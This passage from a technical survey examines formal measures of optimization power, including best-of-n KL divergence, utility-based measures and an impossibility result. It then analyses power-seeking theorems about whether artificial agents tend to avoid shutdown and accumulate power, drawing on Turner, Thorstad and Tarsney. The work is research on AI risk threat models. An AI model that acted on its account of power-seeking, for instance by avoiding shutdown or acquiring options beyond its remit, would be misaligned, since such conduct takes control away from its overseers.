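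An experiment makes the baseline a matter of fact, but someone still has to design it. If the rooms were identical and behaved deterministically, the room without the robot would become tidy either every time or never, and the robot's score would be zero or infinite. A score such as 11 bits comes from variation between trials. If a visitor tidies one room in 2,048, the robot scores 11 bits, but if the sample includes homes with cleaners and one room in eight gets tidied anyway, it scores 3. Both frequencies are facts about the world, but they describe different sets of rooms. The experiment also requires an optimizer that we can take out of the room, which is Demski's point again.

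### Best-of-n sampling

A language model supplies its own baseline because it assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and we can draw as many samples as we like before anyone selects among them. In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n responses, scores them with a reward function and keeps the one with the highest score.

In a 2022 post for OpenAI, Hilton and Gao measure the amount of optimization by how far the selection moves the distribution of responses away from the model's own. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of

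ln (new probability / old probability)

over responses drawn from the new distribution. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose the developer instead keeps drawing responses until one reaches a threshold that one in four meets. Every acceptable response becomes four times as probable as before, so the divergence is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. This equals 2 bits, the same as Yudkowsky's score for a response that just reaches the threshold.

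For best-of-n sampling, the standard formula is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

We can derive it by giving each response a percentile u, between 0 and 1, for its rank in the model's own distribution of rewards. All n samples fall below u with probability uⁿ, so selection multiplies the probability density at u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. For the best of n samples, the average of ln u is −1/n, so the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

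The formula gives a divergence of 0.64 nats for the best of 4 samples, 3.17 for the best of 64, and 10 for the best of about 60,000. According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before optimizing the reward model further began to reduce performance on the true objective.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In their simplest example, a model gives one of two responses with equal probability, and one response is better than the other. The best of n samples is the worse response only if all n samples are, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ.

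| n | Formula, in nats | True divergence with two responses, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.131 |
| 10 | 1.403 | 0.685 |
| 100 | 3.615 | 0.693 |

The formula grows without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 1 bit, because the better response can at most double its probability, from 1/2 to 1.

The error is small when the model is unlikely to produce the same response twice among the n samples. Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For 64 samples and a δ of one in ten million, the error is less than 0.001 nats. But they found that the formula was well above the true value at around 20 samples for short factual prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", where a few responses have most of the probability.

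*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) explains that the formula is exact if every response has its own reward and the rewards vary continuously. With finitely many responses, it is only an upper limit, because merging outcomes can never increase the divergence between two distributions. For example, if rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, choosing the best of 10 produces a divergence of 1.403 nats. If we record only whether the reward is above 1/2, the divergence falls to 0.685 nats, the same as in the two-response example.

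Adding distinctions that the selection ignores, however, does not change the divergence. If a response has two spellings, for example, a selection that ignores spelling multiplies the probability of each by the same factor. This is an improvement on counting, where the colour of the roses could change the score from 2 bits to 0.68.

The developer still has to choose the reference model. Reaching a threshold takes about 10 bits if one in 1,000 responses from the original model meets it, but only 1 bit if the reference is a fine-tuned version and half of its responses do. The divergence also doesn't include a preference ordering. With continuous rewards, keeping the worst of n responses gives the same divergence as keeping the best, so it measures optimization only if we already know whether the selection favors high or low rewards.

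Divergence from the baseline and Yudkowsky's score can disagree even when the baseline and the preferences are fixed. With continuous rewards, taking the best of 7 responses and drawing until a response falls in the top quarter both beat an ordinary sample seven times in eight. The divergence is 1.09 nats for the best of 7 and 1.39 for the top quarter. Yudkowsky's score, averaged over the responses and converted to nats, reverses the order, with 2.59 for the best of 7 and 2.39 for the top quarter. An ordinary sample, with no selection, has a divergence of zero but an average Yudkowsky score of 1 nat.

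## Optimization measures based on utilities and an impossibility result

Yudkowsky's optimization power uses only the order of the outcomes, so it doesn't reflect how much better one is than another. Suppose a system achieves an outcome with utility 10, and the default chance of doing at least that well is 1/8. The score is 3 bits whether the better outcomes have utility 11 or 1,000, though the system has achieved nearly all the available utility in the first case and very little in the second. Altair (2012) raised this problem in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* and noted that it also applies to the bad outcomes a system avoids.

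The ordering can also favour the wrong action. With three equally likely outcomes, a gamble with an even chance of the worst or the best outcome scores higher than getting the middle outcome for certain. This holds even when the utilities are 0, 3 and 4, so that the gamble has an expected utility of 2 and the certain outcome has a utility of 3.

The obvious remedy is to put utilities into the formula, but preferences determine utilities only up to positive scaling and shifting. If either operation changes the score, the score depends partly on how someone wrote the preferences down.

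### Weighting outcomes by their utility

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries replacing the share of default probability with a share of default expected utility. If p is the default distribution, u the utility function and w the worst outcome, the score of an outcome x is −log₂(A/B), where

A = Σ p(y)(u(y) − u(w)), summed over outcomes y at least as good as x,

and B is the same sum over all outcomes. Subtracting u(w) removes the effect of shifting, and taking a ratio removes the effect of scaling.

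The post rejects this measure because it depends on the worst outcome, even if that outcome can't happen. The table shows three equally likely outcomes before and after adding a fourth with a utility of −1,000 and a probability of zero.

| Utility of the outcome achieved | Score | Score with the impossible outcome listed | Yudkowsky's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
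| 10 | 0.68 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

The score depends on how bad the worst outcome is, even if nobody can bring that outcome about. When it is bad enough, all the possible outcomes are about equally far above it, so their utilities stop mattering and the score approaches Yudkowsky's. This is the reverse of the effect described in the post, according to which an impossible terrible outcome can make the score arbitrarily low. The post's reasoning does fit a simpler measure, the logarithm of the ratio of achieved utility to default expected utility, both measured from the worst outcome. The best outcome then scores log₂(10/5.33), or 0.91 bits, and adding the impossible outcome cuts this to 0.007 bits.

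The formula also gives the second-worst outcome a score of zero, whatever its utility, because the worst outcome contributes nothing to either sum. With three outcomes, the middle one therefore scores zero even if it is almost as good as the best, which is the case the measure was supposed to handle. Raising the best outcome's utility from 10 to 1,000 also lowers its score from 0.68 bits to 0.01.

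### Bits that depend on the unit of utility

John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, connects utility to information through codes. An efficient code gives short descriptions to probable states and long ones to improbable states. We can turn any utility function over finitely many states into such a code by giving each state x the probability

P(x) = 2^u(x) / Z, where Z is the sum of 2^u(y) over all states y.

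The description of x then takes −log₂ P(x) = log₂ Z − u(x) bits. Each extra unit of utility shortens the description by one bit, so maximizing expected utility is equivalent to minimizing expected description length.

| Utilities of three states | Description lengths, in bits | Bits saved by moving from worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 | 3.46, 2.46, 0.46 | 3 |
| 10, 11, 13 | 3.46, 2.46, 0.46 | 3 |
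| 0, 2, 6 | 6.11, 4.11, 0.11 | 6 |

Adding a constant to every utility has no effect, because it multiplies Z and every 2^u(x) by the same factor. Doubling the utilities doubles the bits saved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that the bits saved are just the utility gained. If one agent gains 3 units and another gains 4, doubling the first agent's utilities reverses the comparison.

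Wentworth acknowledges that each utility function corresponds to a family of codes, one for every positive multiplier, and his equivalence holds for all of them. This equivalence is enough to restate what an expected utility maximizer does, but it doesn't measure how much optimization has taken place.

A reader of the post gave an example in which the number of bits saved has little to do with the size of the target. Suppose a state of the world takes 100 bits to specify, and an agent dislikes a randomly chosen quarter of the states and likes the rest equally. Reaching a liked state narrows the possibilities from 100 bits to 99.58. In Wentworth's code, moving from a disliked state to a liked one saves 1 bit if the two utilities are 0 and 1, and 50 bits if they are 0 and 50.

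### Growth rates need a zero point

Altair wanted the score to have the same sign as the change in expected utility. He also wanted a constant positive score to imply exponential growth, because optimizers often improve their own means of optimizing. This led him to divide the rate of change of expected utility by its absolute value. For a single step from the default p to the result q, the analogous score is

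(E_q[u] − E_p[u]) / |E_p[u]|,

where E_q[u] is the expected utility under q.

This score doesn't depend on the unit of utility, but it does depend on the zero point. An agent that raises its expected utility from 10 to 12 scores 0.2, and another that goes from 20 to 23 scores 0.15. If we add 10 to all the first agent's utilities, it goes from 20 to 22 and scores 0.1, so the order reverses. If the default expected utility is zero, the score is undefined. The dependence on the zero point comes from the growth requirement, because a quantity that grows exponentially no longer does so after we add a constant to it.

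Altair responds that utility may have a natural zero. An optimizer with no resources can't do anything, so he suggests giving that condition zero utility. It would serve as a zero for utility as birth does for age. But a lack of resources is a fact about an agent's means, and the agent would choose the same gambles whatever number we gave that condition. Altair accepts that his proposal assumes more about utility than von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory establishes.

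### Six requirements

The sequel to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, posted in August 2023, starts from the properties a measure should have. The score is a function of the default distribution p, the distribution q that results from the action, and the utility function u, with finitely many outcomes. The six formal requirements are:

1. Continuity: small changes in p, q or u change the score only slightly.
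2. Scaling: multiplying all utilities by a positive number leaves the score the same.
3. Shifting: adding a constant to all utilities leaves the score the same.
4. Zero: if q has the same expected utility as p, the score is zero.
5. Strict monotonicity: if one action has a higher expected utility than another, it has a higher score.
6. Convex-linearity: if someone chooses between two actions at random, the score of the mixture is the average of their scores, weighted by the probabilities.

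The last requirement comes from the analogy with information theory. Shannon's entropy is the average information of the individual outcomes, and the post requires optimization to be an average over outcomes in the same way. A seventh, informal requirement is that the measure be interesting and not weird. It should offer more than expected utility does, and it shouldn't depend on things like impossible outcomes.

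Continuity can hold only for utility functions that favour some outcomes over others. If we scale all the utilities down towards zero, the score stays constant, but when they reach zero, every outcome is equally good and the score has to be zero.

| Measure | Requirements it fails |
|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's | Continuity, zero, monotonicity |
| Utility-weighted | Continuity, zero, monotonicity |
| Wentworth's bits saved | Scaling |
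| Altair's growth rate | Shifting |

### Why only expected utility is left

According to Proposition 1 of the sequel, a measure satisfies all six requirements only if it is the expected value, under q, of some normalized version of the utility function. The proof goes through the requirements almost one by one.

Let f(x) be the score for getting outcome x with certainty. Every distribution is a mixture of certain outcomes, so convex-linearity gives

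score = Σ q(x) f(x).

Monotonicity then makes f a straight-line function of utility. Suppose three outcomes have utilities 0, 6 and 10. The middle outcome has the same expected utility as a gamble with a 60% chance of the best and a 40% chance of the worst. If the gamble scored higher than the middle outcome, we could make it slightly worse and it would still score higher, despite having a lower expected utility. The same argument rules out a higher score for the middle outcome. So the two scores are equal, and f(middle) is 60% of the way from f(worst) to f(best), just as 6 is 60% of the way from 0 to 10. This works for every outcome, so f(x) = a·u(x) + b, with a > 0.

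If the action changes nothing, q equals p and the score must be zero. This fixes b at −a·E_p[u]. Finally, doubling the utilities doubles every difference between them, so a must halve to keep the score the same. Writing a as 1/s gives

score = (E_q[u] − E_p[u]) / s(p, u),

where s is a unit of utility that may depend on the default distribution and the preferences but not on the action. It must be positive, grow in proportion to the utilities and ignore shifts. Conversely, any continuous s with these properties gives a measure that meets all six requirements.

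One choice of s is the difference between the best and worst utilities. Another is the standard deviation of utility under the default distribution. (A reader of Altair's post similarly suggested dividing by the standard deviation of the expected utilities of the agent's options.) For one agent in one situation, all these measures rank the actions by expected utility. The choice of s matters when we compare agents. Suppose one agent raises its chance of success from 50% to 100% and another from 1% to 20%, with success worth 1 and failure 0. The first agent scores higher if we divide by the range (0.5 against 0.19), but the second scores higher if we divide by the standard deviation of utility (1.91 against 1).

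Impossible outcomes also remain a problem. If we add an impossible outcome worth −1,000 to a list that runs from 0 to 10, the range grows from 10 to 1,010 and every score shrinks by a factor of 101. The standard deviation ignores impossible outcomes, but it is zero when the default result is certain. Every improvement then scores infinity, which violates monotonicity. No other choice of s avoids both problems. If the default result is certain and s ignores outcomes with a default probability of zero, s can depend only on that result's utility, and one utility isn't enough to determine a unit.

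The proof relies mostly on convex-linearity. Without it, we could take the cube of the score above, or apply any other continuous increasing function that maps zero to zero, and the remaining requirements would still hold. Dropping it gives us limited freedom, though, because continuity and monotonicity together already make the score an increasing function of expected utility when the default and the preferences are fixed, and convex-linearity only makes that function a straight line.

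To rank one agent's actions differently, we would have to give up monotonicity. One reader of the sequel saw no reason to keep it. For someone who wants money, getting away with a robbery may well require more optimization than taking a menial job, even if the robbery pays less. The reply was that we may want to credit only useful optimization. The difficulty of an achievement and its value to the agent are different concepts, and Proposition 1 concerns only value.

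The result also leaves open whether some unit would make comparisons between agents informative. The sequel treats the result as fairly strong evidence, but not proof, that no interesting measure meets all six requirements.

*Measuring Optimization Power* had already suggested using utilities to measure how improbably high a plan's expected utility is among all possible plans. If 10 of 1,000 equally weighted plans do at least as well as the chosen one, it scores 6.6 bits. This measure uses only the order of expected utilities, so rescaling doesn't affect it, and Proposition 1 doesn't apply because the measure isn't an average over outcomes. But the score depends on how the plans are counted. If ten ways of carrying out each of the 990 worse plans are listed as separate plans, the score rises to 10 bits.

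### The smallest change that does as well

Scott Garrabrant's proposal does not satisfy convex-linearity. It starts from a measure of how much an action disturbs the world, whether or not the change is useful. The amount of optimization is the smallest disturbance that would have produced at least as much expected utility as the action did.

The measure of disturbance is the KL divergence, as in best-of-n sampling, but here its direction matters. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write it for two distributions P and Q as

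D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x)/Q(x)).

With base-2 logarithms, this is the average number of extra bits needed to describe outcomes drawn from P with a code designed for Q. It is zero when the distributions are the same, and swapping P and Q generally changes it. For an action that raises expected utility, Garrabrant's score is

the minimum of D(p‖r) over all distributions r with E_r[u] ≥ E_q[u].

For an action that lowers expected utility, the score is minus the smallest divergence from q that would restore the default level.

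Suppose there is a good outcome and a bad one, and an action raises the probability of the good one from 0.5 to 0.9. Any distribution that does as well must give the good outcome at least 0.9, and 0.9 itself is the cheapest. The score is

0.5 log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.1) = −0.42 + 1.16 = 0.74 bits.

Which distributions do as well depends only on the order of their expected utilities, so scaling or shifting the utilities doesn't change the score. Convex-linearity fails, as the impossibility result requires. If someone tosses a coin to decide whether to take this action or do nothing, the good outcome has a probability of 0.7 and the score is 0.13 bits, below the 0.37-bit average of the scores for acting and doing nothing.

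Splitting an outcome into parts of equal utility doesn't change the score either. Suppose the good outcome comes in two colours, with default probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. Raising both in proportion, to 0.54 and 0.36, keeps the ratio of default to new probability at 0.5/0.9 for each colour, so the divergence is still 0.74 bits. No other distribution that does as well has a smaller divergence, because merging the colours can't increase the divergence, and after merging it is at least 0.74 bits. If the action instead produces probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, its divergence is 0.94 bits, but its score is still 0.74. The remaining 0.2 bits come from changing the relative probabilities of the colours, which the agent doesn't care about.

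### Which way round to measure the divergence

An agent that makes the good outcome certain gets an infinite score, because the only distribution that does as well gives the bad outcome a probability of zero, so the sum contains 0.5 log₂(0.5/0). It's hard to see why raising the probability of the good outcome from 50% to 100% should count as infinitely more optimization than raising it to 99.9%.

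With D(r‖p) instead, certainty scores 1 × log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit, and the action that raises the probability to 0.9 scores 0.53 bits. In general, making a unique best outcome certain scores minus the logarithm of its default probability, which is also Yudkowsky's score. Researchers use D(r‖p) for best-of-n sampling.

The direction also determines whether impossible outcomes affect the score. Suppose we take the example in which the good outcome is worth 1 and the bad one 0, and add an outcome with a utility of 1,000 and a default probability of zero. In Garrabrant's direction, the score drops from 0.74 bits to 0.0006, because a distribution that gives the new outcome a probability of about 0.0004 has the same gain of 0.4. The seventh requirement was meant to exclude this weirdness, though with a terrible outcome instead of a wonderful one. In the other direction, any distribution that gives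 an impossible outcome positive probability is infinitely many bits from the default, so adding such an outcome doesn't change the score.

Reversing the divergence doesn't solve the problem of outcomes that are merely very unlikely. If the default includes a one-in-a-million chance of an outcome worth 100,000, raising that chance to about five in a million also produces a gain of 0.4, with a divergence of less than 0.00001 bits. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed default, in which extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential, some distribution has an average as high as we like and a divergence as close to zero as we like. Every improvement would then score zero. If the default is light-tailed, the average can't rise much unless the divergence does too.

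When the minimum in the reversed direction is finite and the agent hasn't made the best outcome certain, the distribution that achieves it has the form

r(x) ∝ p(x) · 2^(λu(x)),

with λ just large enough to reach the required expected utility. This resembles Wentworth's code, except that the situation determines the multiplier. If we double the utilities, λ halves and r stays the same.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024) uses the same method to make maximum entropy goal-directedness independent of the unit of utility. This quantity measures how much better a goal predicts an agent's choices than a uniform guess does. In the paper's example, a mouse can go towards a piece of cheese or away from it, with utilities of 1 and −1. If the mouse always goes towards the cheese and we put these utilities straight into an exponential rule, the average log-probability of its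 choices is −0.13. Doubling the utilities raises it to −0.018, although the mouse behaves as before. The paper instead multiplies the utilities by whichever factor best predicts the choices, so the score is 0.69 nats on either scale. If the mouse goes towards the cheese only 80% of the time, the score falls to 0.19 nats.

The measure does not change when the utility function is multiplied by a negative number, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69. For a single decision with better-than-random results, the measure equals the reversed version of Garrabrant's score, with a default that gives every action equal probability. It therefore depends on how we count the actions. If we count walking away from the cheese and running away from it as separate actions, there are three actions instead of two, and the score of the mouse that always goes towards the cheese rises from ln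 2 (0.69) to ln 3 (1.10).

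## Power-seeking theorems and the choice of reward distribution

The measures of optimization all take one agent's preferences as given. To measure power, we have to average over goals, and so decide how much each goal counts. The need for this decision is easy to miss, because money, health and freedom of movement help with almost any goal.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) do this for the states of a Markov decision process. They wanted to test instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same means, such as power.

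### POWER as an average over goals

In their definition, a reward distribution D represents the goals an agent might have. For each reward function R drawn from D, V*_R(s) is the highest expected total of discounted rewards available from state s. The measure is

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s) − R(s)],

where γ is the discount factor and E is the average over D. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't affect. The factor in front turns a total into an average per step, so a reward of 1 at every later step counts as 1.

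Suppose s leads to a choice among n permanent end states, whose rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best plan is to go to the end state with the highest reward, M, and collect M at every later step. This is worth γM/(1 − γ), so the POWER of s is the average of M. Since M is below x only if all n rewards are, which has probability xⁿ, the average is

∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = n/(n + 1).

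A state with one reachable end state therefore has a POWER of 1/2, one with two has 2/3, and one with 99 has 0.99.

Other distributions can reverse the order. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses a simplified version of Pac-Man. Going left leads to a ghost and permanent death, while going right leads to a choice between a cherry and an apple, which are also end states. With uniform rewards, POWER is 1/2 on the left and 2/3 on the right. But if the rewards for the two fruits are uniform between 0 and 0.6, POWER on the right falls to 0.4, below the 1/2 on the left. If D puts all its probability on the reward function that gives 1 for death and 0 for everything else, POWER is 1 on the left and 0 on the right. Turner and colleagues point out that some distributions give an inescapable end state the highest possible POWER.

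Even the units of reward can change the comparison. Suppose an agent is equally likely to want only death or only the cherry, and each goal assigns a reward of 1 to the desired state. Both sides then have a POWER of 1/2. If we raise the reward for death to 2, POWER on the left rises to 1, although an agent that wants death would act as before. POWER averages over goals, so it depends on how their rewards are scaled relative to each other, and the agents' choices don't determine that scaling.

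Counting how often each action is optimal avoids this problem, but the result can disagree with POWER. In an example from Turner and colleagues, going north lets the agent reach three end states, and going northeast lets it reach only two of them. With independent uniform rewards and no discounting, POWER is 3/4 after going north and 2/3 after going northeast. But with probability 2/3, the best end state is one of the two reachable by both routes, and going north is then a detour, so north is optimal with probability only 1/3.

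### Counting permutations instead of choosing a distribution

Turner and colleagues don't rely on any one reward distribution for their main results. They take a set of rewards and consider every way of assigning them to the states. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with rewards of 10, 5 and 0 for the three end states in Pac-Man.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
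| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Four of the six assignments favour going right. If an assignment favours the left, swapping the ghost's reward with the cherry's gives one that favours the right, and swapping it with the apple's gives another. These swaps never produce the same assignment twice, so at least twice as many assignments favour the right as the left, whatever the three reward values are. The result depends on treating the fruits as two states and death as one. Thorstad (2026) uses this dependence in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* by replacing shutdown with a large network of states called Dreamland.

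The theorems apply to distributions over reward functions as well as to single reward functions. The orbit of a distribution D is the set of distinct distributions produced by permuting which states receive which rewards. In Turner and colleagues' definition, state s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many distributions give s strictly more POWER than s′ as the reverse. Ties count for neither side, so "most" can mean exactly half, or even none, as when every state has the same reward.

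They prove that this condition holds whenever the options at s contain a copy of the options at s′. An option here is a pattern of future visits to states, and "contain a copy" means that swapping some pairs of states turns every option at s′ that could be uniquely best into an option at s. The reverse claim fails if s has further options that could be uniquely best. They also prove a similar theorem about which actions are optimal.

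The permutations still need not be equally likely. Suppose we are 90% sure that the rewards are those in the first row of the table, and we give each of the other rows a probability of 2%. Going left is then optimal with a probability of 92%. Four of the six distributions in this belief's orbit favour the right, each giving a 96% probability that going right is optimal, but the one we hold favours the left.

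The count becomes a statement about probability if D stays the same under every permutation, as it does when the rewards are independent and identically distributed. The orbit then contains only D, so a claim about most of the orbit is a claim about D. In the Pac-Man example, going right is optimal with probability 2/3 under any such distribution in which ties have probability zero. The shape of the distribution does not change this probability, but it does affect POWER. If each end state has a 1% chance of a reward of 1 and otherwise gets 0, POWER on the right is nearly twice that on the left, whereas under the uniform distribution it is 4/3 of that on the left.

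Two claims can also each hold for most reward functions without both holding together for most of them. Suppose three doors lead to one, two and three end states, and all six states have different rewards. The best reward behind the two-state door is higher than the reward behind the one-state door in 2/3 of the possible orderings, and the best reward behind the three-state door is higher than the best behind the two-state door in 3/5. Both hold in only 1/3 of the orderings. Turner and colleagues accordingly note that their theorem supports only comparisons between pairs of states.

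### Do permuted rewards say anything about a given agent?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that facts about permuted rewards are "motivationally inert". In his example, an agent values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less, so it chooses to shut down. Many permutations of these values would lead it to avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on its actual values.

The permutations might still matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, say through slightly different training. Thorstad also doubts this. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and it isn't plausible that he could easily have had these values swapped. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, a crime gets the highest value in 18 of the 24 permutations. As we add more crimes, this share approaches 100%, but his chance of having become a criminal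 stays the same. He thinks an agent with a reasonable, if imperfect, capacity for moral learning would be in a similar position.

Turner and colleagues had already acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but added that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. The best reply to Thorstad comes from Turner and Tadepalli, who examine the process that produced the agent rather than the finished agent. They call a decision procedure retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if some permutation of its settings turns every setting that favours the first set into one that favours the second. In one of their toy procedures, the setting is a number from 1 to 6, and Pac-Man goes to the ghost only if the number is 1. Swapping 1 with any other number sends him to the fruit instead. A procedure that always chooses the ghost is not retargetable.

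Training is retargetable if changing the reward changes the trained agent's behavior in this way, which is roughly what developers want from a general method. Permuted rewards then correspond to other agents that the same method would produce. This reply also doesn't assume that the agents act optimally, since Turner and Tadepalli's theorems cover procedures that choose at random or learn imperfectly.

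But a count of settings still isn't a probability, because a developer who knows that the number 1 leads to the ghost can choose 1 every time. Suppose a developer wants the rewards in the first row of the Pac-Man table and makes a mistake one time in ten, with the other five rows equally likely after a mistake. The agent then goes right 8% of the time. With 99 kinds of fruit, this rises to almost 10%. The permutations help predict the result of a random mistake, but not how often mistakes happen. Thorstad's example of the old lady is also a reason to doubt that mistakes in training are random in this sense, because an imperfect moral education seldom swaps the values of helping and robbing.

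### Weighting goals by simplicity

Someone who thinks simple goals are more likely might weight reward functions by 2^(−K), as universal intelligence does with environments. This weighting generally breaks permutation invariance, because some states are easier to describe than others. It also makes the result depend on the reference machine. The hypothetical example below has only three possible goals, each giving a reward of 1 for one end state and 0 for the others.

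| | Machine U | Machine V |
|---|---|---|
| Program that rewards only the ghost | 5 bits | 8 bits |
| Program that rewards only the cherry | 8 bits | 5 bits |
| Program that rewards only the apple | 8 bits | 8 bits |
| Probability that going left is optimal | 80% | 10% |

A permutation-invariant distribution would give the three goals equal weights, so going left would be optimal with probability 1/3. We could restore the symmetry by averaging the weights over all permutations, but this largely removes the preference for simplicity. Suppose 50 of 100 states have a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. A program that rewards the even-numbered states is short, while one that rewards an arbitrary list of 50 states is usually much longer. After averaging, all of the roughly 10²⁹ ways of choosing 50 states have the same weight.

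An argument like the one for the invariance theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that going right is optimal. If swapping the ghost's and the cherry's rewards takes k extra bits, every goal that favours the left has a counterpart that favours the right and has at least 2^(−k) times its weight. The probability is therefore at least 1/9 when k is 3, but the guarantee falls to about one in a million when k is 20. The value of k depends on the machine and on how many bits it takes to specify the states to swap.

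Turner and colleagues' theorem still applies to these weights, since it covers every distribution. But permuting the weights has the same effect as changing the machine. Machine V, for example, could run U's programs and then swap the names "ghost" and "cherry" in the output. The orbit of a simplicity-weighted distribution therefore corresponds to a set of reference machines that name the states differently, and the theorem counts each distinct distribution once. To turn that count into a probability, we would again have to decide how likely each naming is.

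### What holds for every admissible distribution

The philosopher Christian Tarsney avoids some of these problems by asking which conclusions hold under every distribution that could represent ignorance of an agent's goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) considers agents that maximize the expected utility of a final outcome, with at least three possible outcomes and utilities between 0 and 1. He calls a utility function randomly generated if its distribution meets three conditions:

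1. Symmetry: permuting the utilities of the outcomes doesn't change how likely an assignment is.
2. Regularity: every set of utility functions with a positive volume has a positive probability.
3. Non-uniformity: the probability that all outcomes have the same utility is zero.

The symmetry condition presupposes a list of outcomes, so it is no more neutral than that list. But the conditions do not fix the shape of the distribution or require utilities to be independent.

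In this framework, a position gives an agent a choice of lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney defines four ways in which position X can give more power than position Y. The table shows how likely an agent with a randomly generated utility function is to choose X over Y if it breaks ties at random. These results hold for any distribution over utility functions.

| Relation | Definition | Probability of choosing X |
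|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers all of Y's lotteries and others | More than 1/2 |
| Interiority | Y's lotteries all lie in the interior of X's set | 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | X includes Y's lotteries after a permutation of the outcomes, and others | At least 1/2 |
| Permuted interiority | Y's lotteries lie in the interior of X's set after a permutation of the outcomes | More than 1/2 |

Under inclusion, X can't be worse than Y, and some utility functions make one of the extra lotteries strictly better. Slightly different utility functions also make it strictly better, so by regularity there is a positive probability that X is strictly better than Y. Under interiority, the agent can take the best lottery in Y and move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one without leaving X's set. X is then strictly better unless all outcomes have the same utility.

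These two arguments don't use symmetry, so they also work for simplicity-weighted goals on any reference machine, provided that every small region of utility functions has some weight and the uniform utility functions have none. Permuted inclusion and permuted interiority do need symmetry, because they rely on control over one outcome being equivalent to control over another.

Permuted inclusion provides the weakest guarantee because the extra lotteries may appeal only to agents who would choose X anyway. In Tarsney's example, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the lottery from going up into the first of these, so going down gives more power in this sense. But agents who prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 go up, those with the opposite preference go down,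 and by symmetry the two groups are equally likely.

Inclusion covers some familiar examples of instrumental convergence. A dead agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could presumably get the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information also never removes an option, because the agent can ignore it. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, finds it uninteresting to define power so that its usefulness is a tautology. Tarsney replies that the results also imply that an agent with non-uniform preferences will accept a small enough risk to gain power in the sense of interiority. But he concedes that real choices rarely satisfy inclusion or interiority, because most actions close off some possibilities.

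### No convergent goal ranks every pair of options

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions can guarantee that an agent with a randomly generated utility function is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of any two positions as the lower-ranked one.

The proof compares a position with a veto to one with a boost. With four outcomes, the veto lets the agent eliminate one outcome and get each of the other three with probability 1/3. The boost lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. If three outcomes have utility 1 and the fourth has utility 0, the veto guarantees a utility of 1, while the best boost gives an expected utility of 5/6. If one outcome has utility 1 and the other three have utility 0, the best veto gives an expected utility of 1/3 and the best boost gives 1/2.

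Choosing at random which outcome has the different utility makes each distribution symmetric. Drawing the utilities uniformly 1% of the time makes it regular as well. At least 99% of agents then choose the veto under one admissible distribution and the boost under the other, so a ranking that puts either position first is wrong for one of the distributions.

POWER is a number, so it ranks every pair of positions once we choose a reward distribution, but the ranking can depend on that choice. We can calculate the POWER of the veto and the boost by treating the outcomes as permanent end states with independent rewards.

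| How each reward is drawn | POWER with the veto | POWER with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly between 0 and 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| As the square of a uniform number | 0.422 | 0.444 |
| As the square root of a uniform number | 0.753 | 0.741 |

All three distributions are permutation invariant, yet they produce a tie and two opposite rankings. Squaring makes high rewards rare, so raising the chance of the best outcome becomes more valuable, while taking square roots makes low rewards rare, so avoiding the worst outcome becomes more valuable. The ranking therefore depends on how common high rewards are, which permutation invariance does not determine.

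Gallow reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Thorstad reports that Gallow places three constraints on our assumptions about what artificial agents may desire, and argues that few goals are convergent under these constraints. Gallow finds that agents may tend to preserve their options, but disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options by leaving fewer others to interact with. On his view, we can't derive problematic power-seeking without more substantive assumptions about the agents.

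The top of the ranking is more secure, because if an agent could bring about any outcome with certainty, no other position would be better for it under any utility function. Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, so instrumental convergence may be a good guide to agents with a realistic chance of gaining such power. It is less informative about agents in a world with many rivals, where seeking power is risky and may rule out other things an agent could want, such as a quiet private life.

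## Power-seeking theorems and the choice of states

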